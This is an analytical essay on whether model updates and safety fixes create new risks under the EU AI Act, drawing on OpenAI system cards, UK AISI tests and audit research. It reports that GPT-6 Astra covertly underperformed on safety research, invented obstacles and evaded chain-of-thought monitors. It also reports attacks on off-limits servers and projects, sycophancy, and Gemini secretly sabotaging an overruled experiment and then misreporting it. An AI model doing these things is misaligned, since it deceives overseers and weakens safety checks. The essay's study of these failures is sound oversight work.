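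Safety training can also be more durable than these results suggest. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites work by Plaut, who found that safety training in AI agents persisted when developers later trained them to be more helpful.

### From the laboratory to a commercial update

None of these experiments can show how often commercial updates have side effects. The 77% in Meng and colleagues' study is a share of the comparisons they chose to make between particular defences and risks, in models with at most 13 billion parameters. A provider of a leading model typically combines safety examples with much other training, tests several candidates and discards those with obvious faults. These practices should make side effects rarer than in the laboratory, but discarding the obvious faults could also favour candidates with side effects that the provider's tests do not detect.

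The experiments with bad lessons are further from practice. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports a criticism by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic substitute for full training. Little is known about long series of updates. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) review evidence that further training can weaken refusals and privacy protection, but they caution that such results alone do not establish a drift across successive updates. To estimate how often real fixes go wrong, researchers would need a representative sample of updates with the model versions from before and after each, and mostly only the providers have those.

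The experiments also do not measure harm on a systemic scale. When a model with a billion parameters refuses fewer harmful instructions, the danger is small because the model contains little information that an attacker could use. In an advanced and widely used model, even a small change can matter. If users gave the chatbot a million long jobs a month and hidden failures rose by half a percentage point, there would be 5,000 more false reports each month. Whether those reports caused serious accidents would depend on who relied on them and who checked them.

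The chatbot's provider could test whether the refusal training made the model hide more of its failures. It could train one copy of the stored old version on the refusal examples and another on the same amount of harmless material, then give both copies and the original the same long programming jobs. If only the copy with the refusal training hid more failures than the original, and did so again when the provider repeated the training, the refusal training would be the likely cause. If both copies hid more failures, the provider would have to look at how it retrains its models in general. If all three hid failures equally often, the AI Office would have found a problem that existed before the update but that nobody had tested for.

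## What happened when released models were updated

A provider can run that experiment because it has the old version. Everyone else depends on what companies publish about their updates and what users notice afterwards. Most usable comparisons are between one product and its successor, and OpenAI published most of those. Its Astra models are the most capable and expensive, while its newer Sol models handle everyday work at lower cost.

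Many of these updates were meant to make a product better or cheaper. If such an update also makes a model less honest, it shows that updates can have side effects, but it is little evidence about the effects of safety fixes. Updates meant to reduce a risk are closer to the invented chatbot's case, but there are fewer of them.

### Better work, less complete reports

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, mainly to do professional work better and more cheaply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

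The new models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file. A user who asked for a summary of four contracts might get a summary of three, with no warning that the fourth would not open.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes other changes for the worse from the system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Both models had also become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help. OpenAI adjusted their refusals of high-risk requests in response, but this only partly fixed the problem. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI measured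 the unreported obstacles before or after that adjustment.

OpenAI found these problems itself and released the models anyway. It added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. A company that builds on the models without those instructions presumably still encounters the omissions. The cause is not publicly known, and thezvi would like OpenAI to be more curious about why scores get worse.

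A model's failure to mention a missing file is not a systemic risk. Evading monitors more plausibly counts as a source of systemic risk, because the Code of Practice lists the capability to evade human oversight as one. But thezvi accepts that monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

OpenAI cancelled the previous update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, a month before its planned release. The model had improved on what the company calls laziness, taking shortcuts instead of doing a thorough job. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and had not taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it also sometimes proceeded without asking the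 user's permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*: a model that gives up at the first difficulty is lazy, but one that never gives up is more likely to go beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression. In November, the company cited GPT-6.1 Astra in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as a model it had held back to meet its safety standards.

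OpenAI set a good example with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing more than the behaviour it had improved and acting on the result. The model would have passed if OpenAI had tested only for laziness. But laziness is an ordinary product fault, so the case does not show what happens when a provider fixes a systemic risk. An agent that exceeds its permissions could create such a risk, depending on what it can do and access.

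A gain from one update can also erode in later updates that have other aims, so a regulator that checks a fix only once would miss the loss. GPT-6 Astra reported its work much more honestly than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made misleading statements about coding tasks four times as often at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Astra then lost some of that gain, and GPT-6.2 Astra omitted more obstacles from its reports than GPT-6 Astra did.

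### Flattery that passed the tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company wanted the model to make better use of users' feedback, its memory of them and newer data. But many users found the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

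Users posted examples within days. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day, so the episode lasted less than a week. The company could recover quickly because it still had the old version and that version was safe to bring back.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the good scores. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

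GPT-4o had hundreds of millions of users, so it had the reach that a systemic risk requires under the AI Act. A systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced models, and that would have been hard to show for GPT-4o's flattery. In any case, the Act's duties for these models did not apply until August 2025.

A comparison from the same month is harder to interpret. SplxAI, a security company, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. According to CyberScoop, it concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI had advised developers to give GPT-4.1 more explicit instructions, but when SplxAI added OpenAI's recommendations to an existing system prompt, the problem remained and the error rate rose in some cases. Because SplxAI gave both models the same prompt, the comparison is fair for a customer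 who simply switches models, but less fair as a measure of what GPT-4.1 could do with a prompt written for it. As a security vendor, SplxAI also benefits from finding such problems, and going off-topic is not a systemic risk.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for the version of its Grok chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. It told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and users noticed almost immediately.

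xAI apologised on 12 July. It said that the change had been active for 16 hours, that it had led Grok to echo extremist posts, and that the underlying language model was not to blame. The company could identify the responsible lines and delete them, which is far more than OpenAI could do with any of its retrained models.

A few sentences in Grok's instructions, outside the model itself, did more visible damage in a day than most retraining does. This counts against setting the depth of a review by the size or location of a change. The case is still a poor example of systemic risk under the AI Act. Hateful posts on a large platform can harm fundamental rights, but much weaker models can write them, and hate speech is not among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine.

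### A model trained to respect restrictions

The most informative update aimed partly at a risk is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. After agents running on earlier models attacked Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI also made many other changes, including to the data for the first stage of training, so under the Commission's guidelines Astra may be a new model rather than a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is still the closest thing to a large public test of whether a safety improvement has side effects.

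The first six comparisons below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last comes from simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Eastern Eye reported the results in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits server planted near a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
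| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated workplace tasks, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |
| Voiced awareness of being in a test during the same coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Carried out an unauthorised attack in UK AISI's simulations | 6.3% | 29.2% |

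OpenAI's tests show a large improvement in the behaviour it was trying to correct. The company created the tests on warnings and on the automatic reviewer after finishing Astra's training, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. Most kinds of misbehaviour became rarer, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent in the coding tasks.

UK AISI's result points in the opposite direction. Its testers gave the models difficult cybersecurity problems in simulations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects that had nothing to do with the problem. It wrote malicious code, created false identities and made legitimate contributions to win the developers' trust. OpenAI reports a lower figure, 60 out of 499 runs (12%), though this may be a different set of runs. When the testers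 said more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the number fell to 2 out of 500. Astra seems much more likely to respect a limit when it is stated than when Astra has to infer it.

A regulator who saw only OpenAI's tests would conclude that the fix worked, while one who saw only UK AISI's might conclude that it made matters worse. Astra's awareness of tests may have distorted both sets of results. It may have behaved well in OpenAI's tests because it detected signs of a test. Transformer, an AI news publication, raised this concern when the model was released. Astra may also have attacked the imaginary projects in UK AISI's tests because it detected signs that they weren't real.

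OpenAI tried to allow for this by leaving out every coding task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days, found awareness of testing in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

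Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating information there. When testers asked it to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

The available evidence suggests that Astra may be harder to monitor because it is more capable, rather than because of its safety training. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning had grown along with its ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning at all. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. The Code does warn that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later examples harder to detect, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

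Astra fits the legal definition most easily of all these cases. OpenAI rates its cyber capability "Critical", the top level of its own scale, because with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. If such a model sometimes attacks outsiders and is hard to monitor, it raises two of the Code's compulsory risks, cyber offence and loss of control. This does not settle whether the risk is acceptable, because UK AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools.

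### Safety research that Astra quietly did badly

On 20 August 2026, two weeks before the release, OpenAI first noticed a problem that closely resembles the invented chatbot's, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. When the company's researchers used GPT-6 Astra for AI safety research, it added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked and claimed technical obstacles that did not exist. A project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

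OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research. It used pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes these results from OpenAI's report of 4 November.

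Open refusals explain little of the six-point gap. When OpenAI excluded them, five points remained. When it also excluded cases where Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help, 4.7 points remained. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI excluded every case where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

The behaviour also appeared in employees' ordinary work. In 0.25% of their safety requests, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to hold back without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of requests for capabilities research. In one example reported by IT之家, a researcher asked for a data file that included the reasoning of a grading model. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

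Researchers noticed the problem while trying to get their work done. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions. Before the release, UK AISI had looked specifically for sabotage of safety research in its own simulations and found none. OpenAI's report came almost 11 weeks after the first observation, and the company was still developing tests and monitors for the problem at that point.

OpenAI has several clues about the cause but no firm answer. The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and widened to six points as training continued. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in this training tended to rate quiet underperformance higher than both an open refusal and a complete job. One training dataset also made the model more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work on safety grounds. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted that dataset's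 effect from the finished model's parameters. However, this is not a normal way to train a model, and other experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible.

The company considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, offers a similar intuition in a comment that thezvi reproduces. He suggests that safety research resembles the requests models refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse openly. Much of this research involves writing attacks or training other models to evade monitors, which looks dangerous out of context.

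If this explanation is right, the case is an example of training against misuse producing hidden failures. It would also mean that an obvious remedy could make the problem worse, since the gap grew by half when OpenAI told Astra to be careful. But nobody has published a comparison of two copies of Astra that differ only in whether they received the refusal training. The link to a safety measure is therefore unproven, though it is plausible and better supported than in any other public case.

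A drop from 16% to 10% on coding tasks does not in itself damage the Union market, so a regulator would have to show how it could lead to harm on that scale. The most convincing argument involves loss of control. If Astra quietly weakens a test for dangerous behaviour, its developers may release a later model that they would otherwise have stopped. This risk also depends on high capability, since developers would not leave such work to a weak model. The AI Office therefore has good reason to investigate, but it would need to know how often developers rely on Astra for important safety work and how carefully they check the results.

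### GPT-5 and questions about self-harm

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. The change was partly a safety measure, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter users less and to answer risky questions as helpfully as was safe, instead of either complying fully or refusing.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested both models with 120 prompts about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drug and alcohol abuse. In its October 2025 report, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, it judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). Invitations to continue the conversation appeared in 99% of GPT-5's answers and 9% of GPT-4o's.

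OpenAI replied that the group had used the programming interface for developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the results did not reflect improvements made in early October. Both points are relevant to what ChatGPT's users experienced, but they do not explain why the newer model did worse under the same conditions. Chance might explain the difference of 11 harmful answers in 120, which would arise about one time in six between two equally safe models if the answers are treated as independent. The difference in invitations to continue is far too large to be explained by chance.

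Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new way of answering risky questions caused the increase in harmful answers, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Serious harm to vulnerable users could count as harm to public health under the AI Act. But GPT-4o also gave harmful answers to 43% of the prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence that the danger is specific to the most advanced models.

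The October improvements were a more typical safety fix, because OpenAI updated GPT-5 itself. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that the share of answers meeting its standards rose from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using its own automatic graders. The results show that the flagged risk fell, though the 9% of answers that still fell short are a residual risk. They cannot show whether the update changed GPT-5's behaviour in unrelated work.

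### Fixes without a known side effect

Some changes seem to have worked without making anything else noticeably worse. OpenAI gives its workplace agents a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase. In tests OpenAI published with Astra, the policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

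These figures compare the same model with and without the instructions, so there is little doubt that the instructions caused the change. They cover seven kinds of harm, including unauthorised purchases, leaked data and destroyed files. Some rates rose slightly. For example, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of the relevant tests with the policy and 4.3% without it, but a difference this small may be noise. The tests did not measure whether frequent requests for approval would make users careless.

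In OpenAI's tests, Astra also handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused harmless ones less often. Needless refusals are the best-known side effect of safety training. Developers have worried about them for years and have good tests for them. Quiet underperformance on safety research was much less familiar, and OpenAI built its test for it only after researchers had complained.

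An earlier episode followed the same sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that a limited group was using internally. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access. The new tests can show whether the known failures return, but they are less suited to detecting different failures caused by the repair.

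### The limits of the public record

Nearly all the detailed evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI or from evaluators that it allowed to test its models. If a company publishes less, its updates will seem to have fewer side effects, so comparing providers on these cases would put the most open one at a disadvantage. OpenAI also chooses which tests to run and report, and the contrast between its results and UK AISI's shows how much that choice can matter.

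The cases are not a representative sample of updates either. Journalists do not write about updates that cause no problems, so side effects look more common in the public record than they are. The record also omits side effects that nobody recognised, which makes them look rarer. Flattery and praise for Hitler were obvious to anyone who saw them, but Astra's underperformance came to light because some of its users were AI safety experts who could compare it with another model, as few customers could. Nobody knows which distortion is larger. The Future Society counted 143 announced updates up to January 2025, but that count does not resolve the question because a list of announcements does not record how each model's behaviour changed.

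A difference between two models usually has several possible causes, even when it is measured well. Astra and Sol differ in their data, training, abilities and safety measures. The few clean comparisons involve instructions, which a provider can switch on and off without changing the model. The results were mixed. The confirmation policy reduced harm, but an instruction to be careful made Astra's quiet underperformance worse.

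These cases show that an update can change more than its developers intended. Regulators also have a specific reason to check how honestly an updated model reports on its own work, since that honesty declined in GPT-6.1 Astra, in GPT-6.2 Astra and in GPT-6 Astra's safety research. None of the cases yet demonstrates that a fix caused a new systemic risk. GPT-6 Astra comes closest, but even OpenAI, with access to every version and all the training data, has not established the cause.

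## Whether a reassessment can find a risk nobody has flagged

Nobody had asked for the test that exposed the chatbot's hidden failures. A duty to look for new risks after a fix depends on providers being able to find them deliberately. If tests reveal only the faults they were designed to reveal, the duty is much less useful, and a supporter of the narrow check could fairly object that a wider search costs more and finds little.

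### Repeating the old tests

The simplest search is to rerun every test from the previous assessment on the updated model. This works well for behaviour the provider already measures, such as refusals of harmless questions, because the old scores provide a baseline. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed tests can detect only what their designers had in mind, so they miss unexpected changes between versions. If none of the chatbot's old tests compared its reports with its work, the provider could repeat them all and learn nothing about hidden failures.

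A long list of tests also produces false alarms. Suppose the provider runs 50 independent tests on both versions, and each has a 5% chance of showing a change when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92

or 92%, and on average two or three of the 50 tests will raise one. A provider could use this to dismiss a real warning as chance, while a hostile reviewer could find apparent evidence of harm in almost any update.

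The regulator therefore needs to decide, before anyone runs the tests, what will count as a real change. A strict rule might lower each test's false alarm rate to 0.1%, which cuts the chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests to about 5%, but it also makes real changes easier to miss. Suppose the chatbot used to conceal 10% of its failures and now conceals 15%, and the provider examines 500 failed jobs from each version. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the increase about two times in three, but a test with a 0.1% rate would detect it less than one time in five.

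A better approach is to use the first round as a screen, then repeat any test that raised an alarm, using a fresh, larger sample. If the second round also has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one false alarm survives both rounds is about 12%. With 2,000 failed jobs from each version, the second round would almost certainly confirm the real increase if the screen caught it, but the screen would miss it a third of the time. The rule should also state how large a change matters, because a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant.

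### What a clean result proves

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at the usual 95% confidence level:

p ≈ 3/n

A model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail once in 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that means up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to tell. Evaluators would need three million trials without a failure to lower that limit to one a day.

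These figures also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand variations on one programming task provide much less evidence than 3,000 different tasks, and a fault that appears only after six hours of work will not show up in ten-minute jobs. How much the remaining failures matter depends on what they are. A thousand false reports a day about repairs to hospital software could be a disaster, while the same number of badly formatted answers would be a nuisance.

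### Searching without a fixed list

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter, requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, with the aim of finding unexpected behaviour. The duty applies to each systemic risk that the provider has identified, so it covers loss of control but not a danger missing from the provider's list. The Code sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing, but it does require evaluators to test the model in the way people are expected to use it, including with its tools.

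Engineers in other industries have methods that make such a search less dependent on inspiration. Ziosi and colleagues describe hazard and operability studies, in which a team applies prompts such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. If a team applied "less" to the chatbot's reports on finished work, it would soon think of a report that leaves out a failure. Ziosi and colleagues caution that methods developed for bounded, predictable systems are hard to apply to general-purpose models. They also cite a warning that ready-made lists of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness.

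Open-ended testing often produces a suspicion rather than a measurement. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, suspected a problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A provider should decide in advance who can hold back a release because of a suspicion, and how soon someone must develop a proper test for it.

### Using one model to probe another

People can test only a limited number of behaviours by hand. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that automates much of this testing. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then simulates the users and tools as it interacts with the model under test, and it can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of users, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones.

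Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 leading models and found deception, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Some models also tried to expose their employers for wrongdoing, occasionally even when the conduct described in the documents was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic considers the scores more informative for comparing models than as absolute measures, so they suit comparing two versions of a chatbot. Using several judge models makes sense because GPT-5 appeared to rate some OpenAI models more leniently than other judges did.

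The main weakness of scenario testing as a way to find unknown risks is that people still have to think of the scenarios. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, though good at varying them. Models have improved a lot since then, but in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) still started from their own hypotheses and reviewed the transcripts by hand.

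The search found behaviour very similar to the chatbot's. In a fictional AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment, and the project lead overruled it. In one run, Gemini then secretly replaced the experiment's key inputs with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted the change only when asked directly. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the 11 other models took covert action, and it did so once.

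Seeing no sabotage in 20 runs is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be about 14%. Lynch and colleagues also warn that a low rate may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario most likely to provoke that model. They had refined the scenario on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A provider that reuses scenarios refined on its old chatbot could underestimate the new one's faults for the same reason.

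Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The most effective auditing tools used other models to write many varied prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Auditors found it more easily in models trained on artificial documents than in models trained on demonstrations.

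That is discouraging for refusal training, which often uses demonstrations. An accidental side effect may be easier to find than a behaviour that somebody has trained a model to deny. But if the side effect is that the model hides its failures, the auditor cannot rely on it to report this honestly.

### Comparing the two versions

Evaluators can also start by comparing two versions of a model instead of working from a list of dangers. The Joint Research Centre's measures quantify how much a model has changed, and newer methods aim to describe the changes.

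Kempf and colleagues gave 1,000 real user requests to both versions of a model. Another model described how each pair of answers differed, and the researchers grouped similar differences into general statements, such as "one version uses more tables". They then checked these statements on 500 new requests. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found undocumented changes. The share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations had roughly doubled. Neither change is dangerous, but the researchers found both without guessing in advance what to look for.

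The method was also tested on models with planted changes. In a model trained on risky financial advice, it revealed the harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4% of the comparisons. In a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, it missed the assumption because the model never expressed it in its answers. It did reveal that the training had made the answers shorter and less detailed, a loss of quality that a regulator looking for side effects would want to know about.

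The comparison could catch the chatbot's hidden failures only if the requests included long jobs that fail and the model making the comparison inspected the work itself.

Evaluators with deeper access to a model can examine more than its answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes comparing the probabilities that two versions assign to possible next words and collecting the words that best characterise the difference. When a model had been trained on two subjects, the method could separate them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal features to find tendencies that no existing test covers. Such methods might detect a change that rarely appears in answers, but somebody still has to work out what it means for users. When Kempf and colleagues compared probabilities word by word, they found mainly differences in formatting.

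### Reading the training data

A provider can examine the training data before it updates the model. The Code lists reviews of training data as a source of information about systemic risks, though its example is a search for tampering, not for likely side effects. The unlearning experiments suggest that a provider can partly predict from the training data which knowledge a model will lose, but predicting a new tendency is harder. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is still unclear how particular features of the data lead to new behaviour. It also cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents made a model respond badly to specific prompts.

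Someone who read only a sample of the chatbot's training examples could easily miss so few documents. Reading the data is more useful for choosing tests. For instance, if many of the refusal examples end with a short, confident statement, testers should check what the chatbot writes at the end of a failed job.

### Guarantees for a property named in advance

Because no set of tests can cover every possible input, some researchers look for mathematical proof. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start with a property that the provider wants to preserve, such as accuracy on a task. They then calculate a region of parameter values around the current model in which the property provably holds. Every set of parameters θ in that region must satisfy

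E[φ(θ, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct answer is y, E is the average over the relevant inputs, and δ is the worst average the provider will accept. The provider can train the model however it likes, as long as it returns any parameter that training pushes out of the region. If the region allows a parameter to lie between 0.46 and 0.53 and training pushes it to 0.60, the provider can set it to 0.53.

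The guarantee covers only φ. If φ is the share of failed jobs that the chatbot reports as successes, no permitted update can raise that share above δ. But if φ measures only errors in chemistry, an update could make the chatbot hide every failure and still stay within the permitted region. The guarantee therefore covers hidden failures only if the provider thought of them, and found a way to measure them, before the update.

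The original model must also have the property already. The method could in principle protect the old chatbot's honesty during refusal training, but it could not guarantee a cyber-risk limit that the old chatbot already exceeded. Because the provider has to estimate the average from a sample of inputs, the guarantee has some probability of being wrong and applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

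Nobody could yet rely on this method for a whole commercial chatbot. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues demonstrated it on small image classifiers and on the final layers of systems built on larger models. The calculations become less precise as a network gets deeper and wider, which can leave its early layers with almost no freedom to change.

### Releasing the update in stages

Real use can reveal problems that tests miss. The Code's examples of mitigations include staged access, in which a provider gradually lets more people use a model as the provider learns from monitoring. A provider that discovers a problem can return to the previous version if that version is safe enough.

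Suppose the retrained chatbot goes first to a small group who together use it 10,000 times a day, and it hides a failure once in every 1,000 uses. If users notice and report one in 100 of these ten daily failures, the provider will receive about one report every ten days and may treat each as an isolated mistake. The provider would learn more by checking finished jobs at random, because 3,000 checks would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden failure.

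The Code's other suggestions for monitoring include paying people who report faults and monitoring model reasoning that outsiders cannot see. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to its version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories normally cannot delay the evaluators from publishing their findings by more than 30 business days. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models also covers the duty to give evaluators access.

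### Models that recognise a test

Most of these searches rely on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers tried to make simulated scenarios more convincing by rewriting them and adding a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3%. That still leaves more than half of the original rate, and a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

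The greater realism also buried opportunities for misconduct among so much routine material that some models apparently overlooked them. Those models then took fewer unrequested actions even though they were no better behaved.

Anthropic has since added a way to run Petri with the system prompt and surrounding software that a real product uses. Other clues that a model is being tested are harder to remove because they are part of the task. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model would switch off its own monitoring has to give it the chance to do so. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that this kind of test awareness is difficult to eliminate, and that realistic audits often still need detailed descriptions written by people.

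An update can also change how often a model recognises tests, as happened when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models against covert actions. This can make a comparison between versions misleading. Suppose both versions of the chatbot hide 10% of their failures when they do not suspect a test, and none when they do. If the old version suspects a test 5% of the time and the new one 40%, the tests will show the chatbot hiding 9.5% of failures before the update and 6% after. The chatbot will seem more honest although nothing has changed for its users.

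However, awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. Evaluators should report test awareness for both versions of a model, but they cannot correct the results by assuming that awareness always hides misconduct.

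### Access and time for evaluators

Many outside evaluators can only send requests to a model and read its answers. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this testing detects too few risks, though they recognise that deeper access creates security concerns for developers. Under the Code, signatories should give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, output probabilities, internal signals and a version of the model with few safety measures. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

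In April 2026, Uuk asked the Commission on behalf of the Future of Life Institute to address evaluators' access to models and the time allowed for evaluations in its implementing regulation. He proposed that evaluation periods depend on the model's complexity and risk, and that the Commission be able to extend them at any stage. Uuk argued that evaluators need more time partly because they must account for models that behave differently when they detect a test. The institute also wanted the Commission to be able to test models with and without their safety measures.

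The regulation that the European Commission adopted in July gives the Commission strong powers of access. It can ask for a model's parameters, the access that employees have, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. Providers must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The regulation doesn't mention versions without safety measures, either to include them or to rule them out. It also doesn't say how long evaluations should last. The only time limit in its article on access is the provider's deadline for granting it. The Commission can therefore take as long as it needs, but evaluators have no minimum period to insist on.

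The Commission can also specify how quickly the model must respond and how much work it must handle at once. If each of the chatbot's programming jobs takes two hours, the AI Office would need 250 days to run 3,000 of them one after another, but five days if it could run 50 at a time.

### The burden of proof when a search finds nothing

Suppose the provider and the AI Office both search the retrained chatbot for side effects and find none. Under the Code, the provider must still justify the remaining risks, with a margin for weaknesses in its tests, so this result may not be enough to justify the update. The Commission may still be unable to request further mitigation, because it first needs a substantiated concern.

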